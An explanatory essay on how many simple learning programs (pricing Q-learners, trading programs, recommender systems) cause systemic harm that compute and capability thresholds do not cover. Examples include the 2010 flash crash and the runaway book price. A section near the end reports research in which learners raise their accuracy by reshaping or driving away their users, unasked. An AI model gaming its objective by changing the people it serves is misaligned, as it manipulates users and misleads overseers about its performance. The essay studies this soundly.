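# Harms from many simple learning algorithms, and what compute and capability thresholds miss

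## Simple learners, systemic harm and threshold rules

Many government and company rules for advanced AI are threshold rules, meaning they apply to a model only once it passes a threshold. The threshold may be an amount of computation used to train the model or a dangerous ability it shows in tests. Either way, whether the rule applies depends on a property of a single model. Threshold rules usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

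Much of the software that acts in markets and on online platforms is far simpler than a frontier model. It sets prices, bids for advertising space, ranks posts or trades shares, and some of it learns by a rule that fits on one line. A simple learner is a program that adjusts its actions from feedback by a basic rule, with no general abilities and little computing power. One simple learner is seldom much of a worry, but several, often with different owners, can push one another towards results that nobody chose, such as prices above the competitive level or auctions that raise too little money. A threshold rule that applies only to models above a set level of compute or capability would not cover these programs.

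### What the thresholds measure

A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, the European Commission's current text of the provision). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach the European threshold. The paper estimates the computing cost at about 7 million dollars.

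A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. OpenAI has set several for its own models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the company's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for its release.

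OpenAI learned this by testing a model that already existed. Much of the appeal of counting FLOPs is that a developer can estimate the count before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, as Heim and Koessler point out. A firm that rents out the processors can also check the count without seeing the model. A recital in the *AI Act Documents* similarly argues that developers allocate computing power so far ahead that they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says governments use compute as a proxy for a model's abilities because people often discover those abilities only after training or even release. Test results can also be open to dispute. In February, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI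 that does AI research, was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Few defenders of compute thresholds expect them to be enough on their own. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because more compute only tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions only tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities only tend to bring more risk. They want to use the threshold as a first filter, followed by closer tests, and they argue that most AI requirements should not depend on compute. They also grant that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, which they expect other rules to cover in part. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise treats the compute threshold as a useful pre-screen that does not govern what happens after training. It would therefore be unfair to fault a threshold merely for letting a small program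 through, and the harder question is whether anything else catches the harm.

### The competitive benchmark

To call a price too high, one needs a price to compare it with. Take two shops that sell similar goods, which for simplicity cost them nothing to supply. Each week a shop sells 12 units, less 2 for every euro of its own price, plus 1 for every euro of its rival's price. If both charge €4, each sells 8 units and earns €32. If both charge €6, each sells 6 units and earns €36. A shop's weekly profit in all four combinations is:

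| | Rival charges €4 | Rival charges €6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges €4 | €32 | €40 |
| Shop charges €6 | €24 | €36 |

A shop earns more this week by charging €4, whatever its rival does. Both shops therefore charge €4, though both would earn more at €6. The result is the same if they can charge any price, because the best reply to a rival's price p is (12 + p)/4, and 4 is the only price that is the best reply to itself. Economists call such a pair of choices a one-shot Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain in a single round by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium price is the competitive benchmark, and any price above it is supracompetitive. In this example, €6 is also the joint monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would choose.

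The goods cost the shops nothing, but the competitive benchmark is still €4 because the products differ a little and each shop keeps some customers when it charges more than the other.

### How a simple learner works

A program could set one shop's prices without being given any of these figures. It would receive last week's two prices, choose a price and then receive the resulting profit. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is a common rule for learning from so little. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) describes it as a "primitive" form of learning that can still underlie far more sophisticated devices.

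The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. With two possible prices there are four situations (last week's pair of prices) and two actions, so the table has eight cells. Each cell holds a running estimate of the total profit that follows from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every step the program corrects one cell:

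new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the situation, or state, in which the program acted, and a is the action it took.
- Q(s, a) is the estimate in that cell before the correction.
- r is the reward, here the week's profit.
- s′ is the state that came next, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in its row, taken over every available action a′.
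- δ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later profit count for less.
- α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate.

Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9. At that discount, €32 a week forever is worth €320 in total and €36 a week is worth €360, so sensible estimates fall near those numbers. Suppose both shops charged €6 last week, and the program's estimate for answering with €4 is 350. It tries €4, the rival stays at €6, and the profit is €40. The program is now in the state "I charged 4, the rival charged 6", where the highest estimate in the row is 330. The corrected estimate for answering with €4 is 0.9 × 350 + 0.1 × (40 + 0.9 × 330) = 315 + 33.7 = 348.7.

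The price cut earned the largest weekly profit in the table, but its estimate still fell because of the low 330. A row can end up with such a low number if, in earlier weeks, the rival tended to answer a price cut with one of its own. The program has only eight numbers, with no theory of the rival and no wish to cooperate with it, but numbers like these can lead it to avoid cutting its price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that Q-learning sellers regularly reach prices above the competitive level. *Artificial Collusion* objects that they do so too slowly to matter to a real firm.

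A program that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better, so it has to explore. The simplest method, called ε-greedy, is to pick at random among all actions with a small probability ε and otherwise take the one with the highest estimate. With two prices and ε at 0.1, the program charges the price with the higher estimate 95% of the time. Exploration costs money when the experiment turns out badly. The programmer fixes the amount of exploration in advance, and Q-learning does not try to find the ideal amount.

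Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the odds of each outcome of an action in a given state stay the same. A rival that is also learning breaks the last condition, because it may respond differently to the same price cut next month. Calvano and colleagues explain that there is no general proof that several Q-learners together will settle down at all, let alone on good strategies. Researchers have to run the programs to see what happens, which is largely why so much of the evidence on learning programs comes from simulation.

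None of this takes much computing. The sellers in that study needed on the order of hundreds of thousands of interactions before their behaviour settled. A million updates at a hundred operations each, a generous estimate for a small table, would take 10⁸ FLOPs. A billion such programs would together use 10¹⁷ FLOPs, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. They would fall outside Article 51 in any case, because a table of prices is not a general-purpose model.

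A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is another simple learner, but it does not use states. It chooses from the same list of actions every round and sees the reward only for the one it picks. It must divide its rounds between the action with the best record so far and actions it hasn't tried often enough to judge. A shop that tests three prices on its website and gradually shifts customers towards the most profitable one could use a bandit.

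No-regret learning rules guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, or below it, as the rounds go on. Regret is the total reward of the best single fixed action, chosen with hindsight, minus the reward the program earned. In the two-price example, a shop that charges €6 every week against a rival that does the same has a regret of €4 a week, because always charging €4 against the rival's €6 would have earned €40 a week instead of €36. Two no-regret shops therefore cannot both stay at €6. However, regret is calculated with the rival's past actions held fixed, so it leaves out how the rival would have responded to a different choice.

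### Harm without a faulty part

Systemic harm is harm to a market, a platform or the public that arises from the interaction of many actors rather than from a fault in one system. If a shop's program misplaces a decimal point and sells at €0.60, the fault is in one system, and an engineer can find it by examining that system. If both shops' programs settle on a price of €6, buyers at each shop pay €36 for 6 units instead of €32 for 8, even though each program is raising profit as its owner intended.

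Testing one of these programs alone could even be misleading. If the program competes with a shop that charges €6 every week, the convergence proof applies because the rival never reacts. With the right exploration and learning rate, the program then learns to charge €4. An inspector who saw only this test would conclude that the program undercuts its rivals.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, raise the same problem for much stronger systems. They write that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact, and that errors that are tolerable in one system may compound across a network. They list legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused as an open question. They are mainly concerned with advanced agents, where they expect the worst effects, but they note that many of the risks also apply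 to simpler systems. It is an empirical question whether simpler systems do enough damage to justify their own rules.

### Fixed rules, mutual learners and shared vendors

People often use "algorithmic pricing" for three quite different arrangements, and the same confusion turns up in trading and in auctions.

Some programs follow fixed rules and learn nothing. If one shop's software always charges €1 more than its rival and the rival's software always matches that price, prices climb without limit. Anyone who read both rules could have predicted this, but each owner normally sees only their own.

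Mutual learners are programs that adapt to one another, like two shops that set prices by Q-learning. Reading their code helps much less, because the one-line update rule contains no price or plan. Their behaviour develops from the history of play, so the same two programs may behave differently on different runs.

Rivals may also buy their software from one vendor, which may see private data from both shops and recommend a price to each. High prices could then come from the pooled data or from a choice in the product's design, without any learning between the rivals. In that case, an investigator has one company to question. But a shared vendor does not rule out learning between rivals. Two shops can license the same program and run separate copies that exchange nothing, and if those copies learn, they are mutual learners.

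All three arrangements can produce the same €6 shelf price, and price records alone are often not enough to distinguish them. Recommendation feeds fit these categories least well. They are closest to mutual learning, with users as the other party that adapts. The evidence since 2010 covers all three arrangements, and each result in the following sections is labelled as fixed rules, mutual learners or shared vendor.

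## Trading and pricing programs that fed on each other, from 2010

In two well-known early cases, programs that followed fixed rules drove one another to absurd prices. In May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. In 2011 two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology book above $23 million. Researchers have since put learning programs into a simulated financial market and found a less visible kind of harm.

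### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall, and each contract was then worth about $50,000. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited reprint of the report's summary, traces the fall to one large sale in a market already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

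At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it already held. The program targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very rapidly and seldom holds much for long, were among the first buyers and built up about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares elsewhere, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

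Between 2:41 and 2:44 the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts to bring their holdings back down, and the E-mini lost about 3%. There were too few outside buyers, so the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

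At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The fall in the E-mini also disrupted trading in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and the fall triggered these pauses at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave their firms with unwanted positions. A significant number of firms left the market altogether. Some orders to sell at any price could then be filled only at "stub quotes", which are offers far from the market price that market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.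 By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indices closed about 3% down on the day.

Pausing trading is prudent for a single firm and may hardly affect the market, but the regulators concluded that a crisis can develop when many firms withdraw at once.

### Why selling by volume creates a loop

A blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), treats the sell program as a case of positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Pacing a sale by volume makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. The program counted those trades too, so it sold faster.

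The strength of such a loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Let S be the program's sales in one minute and B the trading that would have happened anyway. Let k be the number of contracts that change hands for each one the program sells, counting the sale itself. Then:

S in the next minute = 0.09 × (B + k × S)

If k is 1, an extra sale leads to 0.09 further sales in the next minute and 0.0081 in the minute after that, so the effect soon dies out. If k is 5, the extra sale eventually leads to about 0.8 further sales in total. Once k exceeds about 11, as when a contract passes through a dozen hands within a minute, each sale leads to more than one further sale a minute later, and selling accelerates until the order runs out or something breaks the loop.

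The regulators' figures suggest that the loop was weaker than the rule implies. Fast traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the volume, so the total was roughly 420,000. A 9% share would have been about 38,000 contracts in those three minutes, but the program sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes before the pause. It still finished the sale in about 20 minutes, whereas the same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

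### The dispute over the cause

The sale alone doesn't explain the crash very well. It made up only about 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day, and the program sold more than half of its contracts after the price had hit its low and was rising again. It sold those last 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes. A market that could absorb them so quickly should have been able to absorb the first 35,000, unless something else had gone wrong.

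Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied how the fast traders behaved, using records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They used the first three days to find the accounts that buy and sell all day while holding little, then classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. Even during the crash, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could pass along a sale of 75,000 contracts but could not absorb it.

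The researchers then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the researchers found little evidence that the fast traders' pattern did. As part of their usual pattern, fast traders sold just before the price dropped. On the three earlier days, they made about 34% of the sales that took up a standing offer to buy at the best price. Their share rose to 55% for the last 100 contracts before a fall in that price, and dropped to 15% just after it.

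In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues said that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They argued that this way of trading slightly speeds up price changes in a calm market, without pushing prices in either direction, but makes prices fall further when sellers far outnumber buyers. The published version draws no causal conclusions from the way holdings and prices moved together. If the draft is right, an inspector who watched these firms on 5 May, the day before the crash, would have seen much the same behaviour as on 6 May.

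Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. As Menkveld (2017) explains, arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others by buying in the seller's market and quickly reselling elsewhere. If they stop, the seller meets only local buyers. Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares had already drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices separated first were the first to fall. At the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so anyone able to trade both could have profited from the difference. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the poor prices the fund company got lost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of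 its order.

Other evidence fits this account less well. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or similar products as prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group of traders that probably included arbitrageurs took up most of the gap between long-term sellers and long-term buyers. Both accounts could be true if some firms kept trading, but too few to hold the two prices together. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*.

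*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) attributes the crash partly to a small trader who placed large orders that he meant to cancel, a trick known as spoofing. Yueshen lists a fraudulent trader among the possible causes but thinks the true cause is still unknown. The order of events is fairly well established, but it is uncertain how much each factor contributed.

The sell program followed a fixed rule, and none of these explanations requires any trader's software to have learned anything. Most of the fall in share values reversed within the hour, but some losses lasted. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, so an investor whose shares sold automatically at half price had to bear the loss. Later writers sometimes overstate the crash. An essay on AI agents from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute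 (SIPRI), for example, presents it as a precedent for catastrophic interactions between AI systems, at a cost of about $1 trillion.

### The $23 million book

Two much simpler programs interacted on Amazon in 2011. A researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist, was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones were priced at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he checked the page every day until he had worked out both sellers' pricing rules.

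Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath evidently wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. Bordeebook had a better reputation with customers, so it could list a copy at a higher price and, if someone ordered it, buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

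One round of both rules multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. A price that starts at $100 therefore reaches 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after n rounds:

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 50 | about $14.6 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

With one round of repricing a day, the price doubles about every three days and passes $23 million in under eight weeks. Bordeebook's actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was down to $106.23, which Eisen assumed was because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97.

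Both programs followed fixed rules and did not learn. At $20 million they were still applying the multipliers they had used at $100, and neither adjusted for whether the book was selling. The whole climb from $100 would have taken 104 multiplications.

Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed, because the program sets its own price once and then leaves it unchanged. When the two rules respond to each other, prices keep rising only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. Since profnath undercut by 0.17%, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have been enough, though with a small mark-up prices would have taken far longer to become absurdly high.

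Chiodo and Müller acknowledge that the damage was trivial, but use the case to illustrate what they call algorithmic collisions, in which rules that are sensible separately produce a bad result together. They also point out that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of programs, from one pair with two programs to 190 pairs with 20.

Their other examples include Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to a server, so the firm's system failed to record completed orders and kept placing them again. That was a fault in one firm's system, whereas in the flash crash and the pricing of the fly book, the programs followed their owners' instructions.

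### When the traders learn

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied mutual learners. They first worked out in theory how well-informed speculators might collude in a financial market, then ran simulations in which programs replaced the speculators and learned from their own profits. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the programs as Q-learners that repeatedly play a trading game. The game extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle.

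In Kyle's model, some traders know more than others about what a share is worth. Other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, so their orders look random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. An informed trader who buys a lot therefore pushes up the price they pay and reveals part of what they know.

A stripped-down example shows what there is to gain from collusion. Two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. One speculator's profit, in thousands of dollars, is:

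| | Other buys 3,000 | Other buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculator buys 3,000 | 18 | 15 |
| Speculator buys 4,000 | 20 | 16 |

Buying 4,000 pays better whatever the other speculator does, so in a single round both buy 4,000 and earn $16,000 each. If both held back to 3,000, they would earn $18,000 each. This is the same structure as the pricing example with two shops, except that the speculators collude by placing smaller orders instead of charging higher prices. Smaller orders also make the market price less informative, because it rises by only $6 towards the true value of $12 when the speculators hold back, compared with $8 when they compete.

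Dou and colleagues found that their programs sustained profits above the competitive level in two ways, without any agreement, communication or intent, and that this made the market less efficient.

One is a price-trigger strategy. The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the price. In the example, a rise of $7 when both should be holding back suggests that the other bought 4,000. The cheated speculator can respond by also buying 4,000 for a while. The extra order gained the cheat $2,000 once, but each round of punishment costs the cheat $2,000 compared with holding back. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Random orders from other people can hide a cheat or set off a punishment when nobody has cheated.

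The other route is a learning bias that the programs share, which requires no punishment. Such a bias can arise from the way a Q-learner responds to bad luck. Suppose random orders push the price up by a further $4. That costs a speculator $16,000 on an order of 4,000 shares but only $12,000 on one of 3,000, so the profit from large orders varies more. After a few unlucky rounds, the program's estimate for the large order may drop below its estimate for the small one. It then seldom tries the large order, so the mistaken estimate is rarely corrected. Good luck does less lasting damage, because a program that overestimates the profit from an action keeps taking that action and soon corrects its estimate. If both speculators learn by similar rules, both can drift towards small orders and earn collusive profits, even though neither is responding to the other.

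The difference affects how long the profits would last. Programs that punish cheating retaliate against a newcomer who places large orders. If the programs only share a bias, a trader with better software could buy 4,000 shares and earn $20,000 without provoking a response, at least until the others learned to do the same. Profits from a shared bias therefore look more fragile, unless most traders use similar software. That could happen without firms exchanging any data, if they license the same learning program from one vendor.

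Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he counts, with its variants, 322 times in 44 pages. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves rule out any agreement or intent. His objection is fair for the shared bias, which involves no coordination, but weaker for price triggers, where each program's restraint depends on the threat of retaliation. In either case, renaming the behavior would not change its effect on the people on the other side of the trades.

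A more serious limit is that the evidence comes from what Dou and colleagues call a "theoretical laboratory". It shows that simple learners can reach these profits in a market built on Kyle's model, but not how often trading firms' programs do so. Real cases could be hard to spot. A price of a penny for a share or $23 million for a book is obviously wrong, but in the example with two speculators the price rises by $6 instead of $8, and an outsider who does not know the share's true value would have no reason to find that odd.

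## Recommender systems retrained on their own effects, from 2014

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos, films or products to show each user. Like the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulated market, it learns from results it helped to produce, but here most of the other participants are people. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues found, in records from the film site MovieLens, that the films the site recommended and the films users engaged with both became less varied over time. They asked whether people's interests tend to narrow anyway, which Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues later studied with theory and simulation in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019).

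### How the loop works

A typical recommender system estimates how likely a user is to click on each candidate item and shows the items with the highest estimates. The platform records the user's clicks and later retrains the system on them. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it next learns from. Users can't click on items they never saw, so the recorded clicks reflect both what users like and what the system showed them.

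A very small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a site has two equally good videos, A and B, and starts with one recorded click for each. It shows each visitor one video, chosen with probability proportional to its clicks so far, and every visitor clicks on the video shown.

The first visitor is equally likely to see either video. If it is A, the count becomes 2 to 1, and the second visitor sees A with probability 2/3. The chance that both visitors see A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both see B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. In general, after n visitors, A is equally likely to have gained any number of clicks from 0 to n.

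To see why, take any particular order of visits in which A gains k clicks and B gains n − k. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such orders, so the total probability that A gets k clicks is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n.

A's share of the clicks eventually settles, because after 10,000 clicks one more visitor hardly changes it. The final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so in one case in five, one of the two identical videos ends up with over 90%. The site's owner would see a steady 90% and could easily mistake it for a measurement of taste, but a rerun from the same start might give 40%.

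If the site always shows the leading video, and picks at random only when the two are tied, the first click puts one video ahead by 2 to 1. Every later visitor then sees that video, and its share approaches 100%.

Always showing the leader can also lock in the worse video. Suppose visitors click on A half the time they see it and on B 60% of the time. The site chooses which to show by coin toss until somebody clicks. The first click goes to A with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.30), or about 45%, and in that case B never appears again. If the site instead shows videos in proportion to their clicks, B eventually takes over, but very slowly. A's share shrinks roughly with the sixth root of the total number of clicks, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a million times as many clicks.

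An engineer could avoid most of this by dividing each video's clicks by the number of times it appeared, and by showing both videos often enough to get a fair estimate. A bandit algorithm does roughly this. But the fix works here only because there are two videos, every visitor has the same tastes, and those tastes never change.

### Retraining with fixed tastes

Real recommenders usually predict one person's choices partly from the choices of similar people. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated what happens to such predictions when the recommender is retrained on choices it influenced. The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items every round. Each user picked one item a round, never the same one twice, and was more likely to pick items near the top of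 the recommender's list.

They tried four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to users' tastes, one used the choices of a user's friends, and one used matrix factorization to find hidden patterns in who had picked what. For comparison, they added a recommender that ordered items at random and an ideal one that was given every user's true tastes. In one version, the systems trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

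The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that at least one had picked. If two users pick 50 items each and have 20 in common, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable because some users have similar tastes, so the researchers looked only at overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

After a single training, similar users temporarily became slightly more alike than the ideal. With repeated retraining, all four common recommenders made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued what they picked. The popularity ranking had the largest effect on randomly paired users. Users who got less value from the system tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that people with unusual tastes may be harmed more.

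The simulation's design probably explains part of the difference between the two versions. A system that trains only once can recommend only the items that existed then, and users never pick an item twice, so its influence was bound to fade. The repeatedly trained systems also had 90 rounds to affect users instead of 50. Still, the simulation shows that people's choices can converge even if their tastes never change. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting some clicks more than others during retraining could both reduce the convergence and raise users' satisfaction.

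### When tastes change too

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user whose tastes change. The user has an interest score μ for each of 100 items, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and clicks on an item with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ), which is 50% at a score of 0 and about 73% at a score of 1. Clicking on an item changes its score by a small step, and ignoring it changes the score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

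For an item with a step of 0.01 and a score of 1, the average change each time it appears is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.0046 upwards. At a score of −1, the average change is the same size but downwards. Mild interest and mild dislike therefore both tend to grow stronger. For some items the step is negative, and the user's interest falls with each click.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests "degenerate" if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens with probability 1 if the system keeps showing an item forever. Essentially, the user's interest score for the item must have some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain level and some chance of falling whenever it is below that level. Under these conditions, the recommender can change only the speed of the drift unless it stops showing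 the item.

They compared five recommenders, each of which chose five items a step for 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest under a system that knew which items clicks would reinforce most, and second fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five. Drift was slower under two bandit algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random choice. Under every system except random choice, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

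More accurate prediction can therefore make the narrowing worse. Adding a little random exploration made the system that knew the user's interests narrow them faster, because it occasionally turned up an item in which the user's interest could grow even further. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items worked better. When the pool grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under both bandit algorithms and under random choice, but not under the two systems with perfect knowledge.

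These results depend on the assumption that clicking strengthens interest. Someone who watches three cooking videos may want a fourth or may be sick of cooking, and the paper doesn't establish which is more common. The paper acknowledges that interest can't be observed directly, so anyone looking for this drift on a real platform would need a good substitute measure.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

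A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time for half of a site's visitors and 60% of the time for the other half, for an average of 75%. If the second half leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, though its predictions for any given person are no better.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike asked when a learning program would start to improve its results by changing its audience. An ordinary training step compares a prediction with the click that followed and takes no account of who will visit next week. But developers sometimes add an outer loop, which runs many versions of the program at once and replaces the worst with copies of the best. If one version happens to drive away unpredictable visitors, its results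 improve and the outer loop copies it, although nobody asked for that behaviour.

The researchers built a toy news site with a very small neural network as its recommender. Seeing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article visited more often. An outer loop ran 20 copies of the recommender and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With the outer loop, predictions improved faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

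At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop made users change more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed the experiment so that recommendations change users, which means it shows only what the outer loop adds. As a remedy, they kept moving each learner to a different copy of the site so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in two simpler tests but not on the news site.

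One of those simpler tests shows that the problem can arise without an outer loop. In each round, a program could take an extra half point, but doing so lowered its reward in the next round by a full point. The program used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so later rewards should have had no effect and it should always have taken the half point. In three of five runs, it instead passed up the half point 80 to 90% of the time. Because the program usually repeated its last action, most of its experience of taking the half point came from rounds in which its previous choice had already lowered the reward. This reduced its estimate of the action's value. Passing up the half point raised the program's total reward, but it also meant that setting the discount factor to 0 had not made the program short-sighted.

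Users can also sort themselves without any outer loop, by staying where predictions suit them. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) modeled groups that grow if they get accurate predictions and shrink if they don't. If the system trains only once, the group it initially predicts best eventually takes over, and average accuracy rises throughout. Retraining can let several groups survive. This balance is unstable with unlimited data and computing power, but the imperfections of ordinary training, such as limited data, can make it stable.

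Competition between recommenders may help. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2024) analysed several services that retrain on whichever users they attract. In every lasting outcome, each group of users ends up with a single service. Predictions are more accurate when there are more services, so several interacting learning programs do better than one. But the model assumes that users want only good predictions from a service, so the result can't show whether the sorting is good for them in other ways.

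### Creators as a second population of learners

People who make posts and videos also respond to the ranking. A creator who tries two kinds of headline and makes more of whichever gets more views follows much the same rule as a bandit algorithm. When many creators do this, the recommender retrains on clicks on whatever they have made, and each side learns from the other. Pricing programs learn from each other in a similar way, but here many of the learners are people. Chaney and colleagues noted that Amazon and Netflix were already producing content based on data about their customers' behaviour, so a recommender can change which items exist as well as their order.

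Suppose half of all posts are angry and half are calm, and the ranking gives each angry post three views for every two that a calm post gets. Angry posts then receive 60% of the views. Creators notice, and within a year 80% of posts are angry. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, simply reflects what creators post:

| | Angry share of a chronological feed | Angry share of a ranked feed |
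|---|---|---|
| Before creators adapt | 50% | 60% |
| After creators adapt | 80% | 86% |

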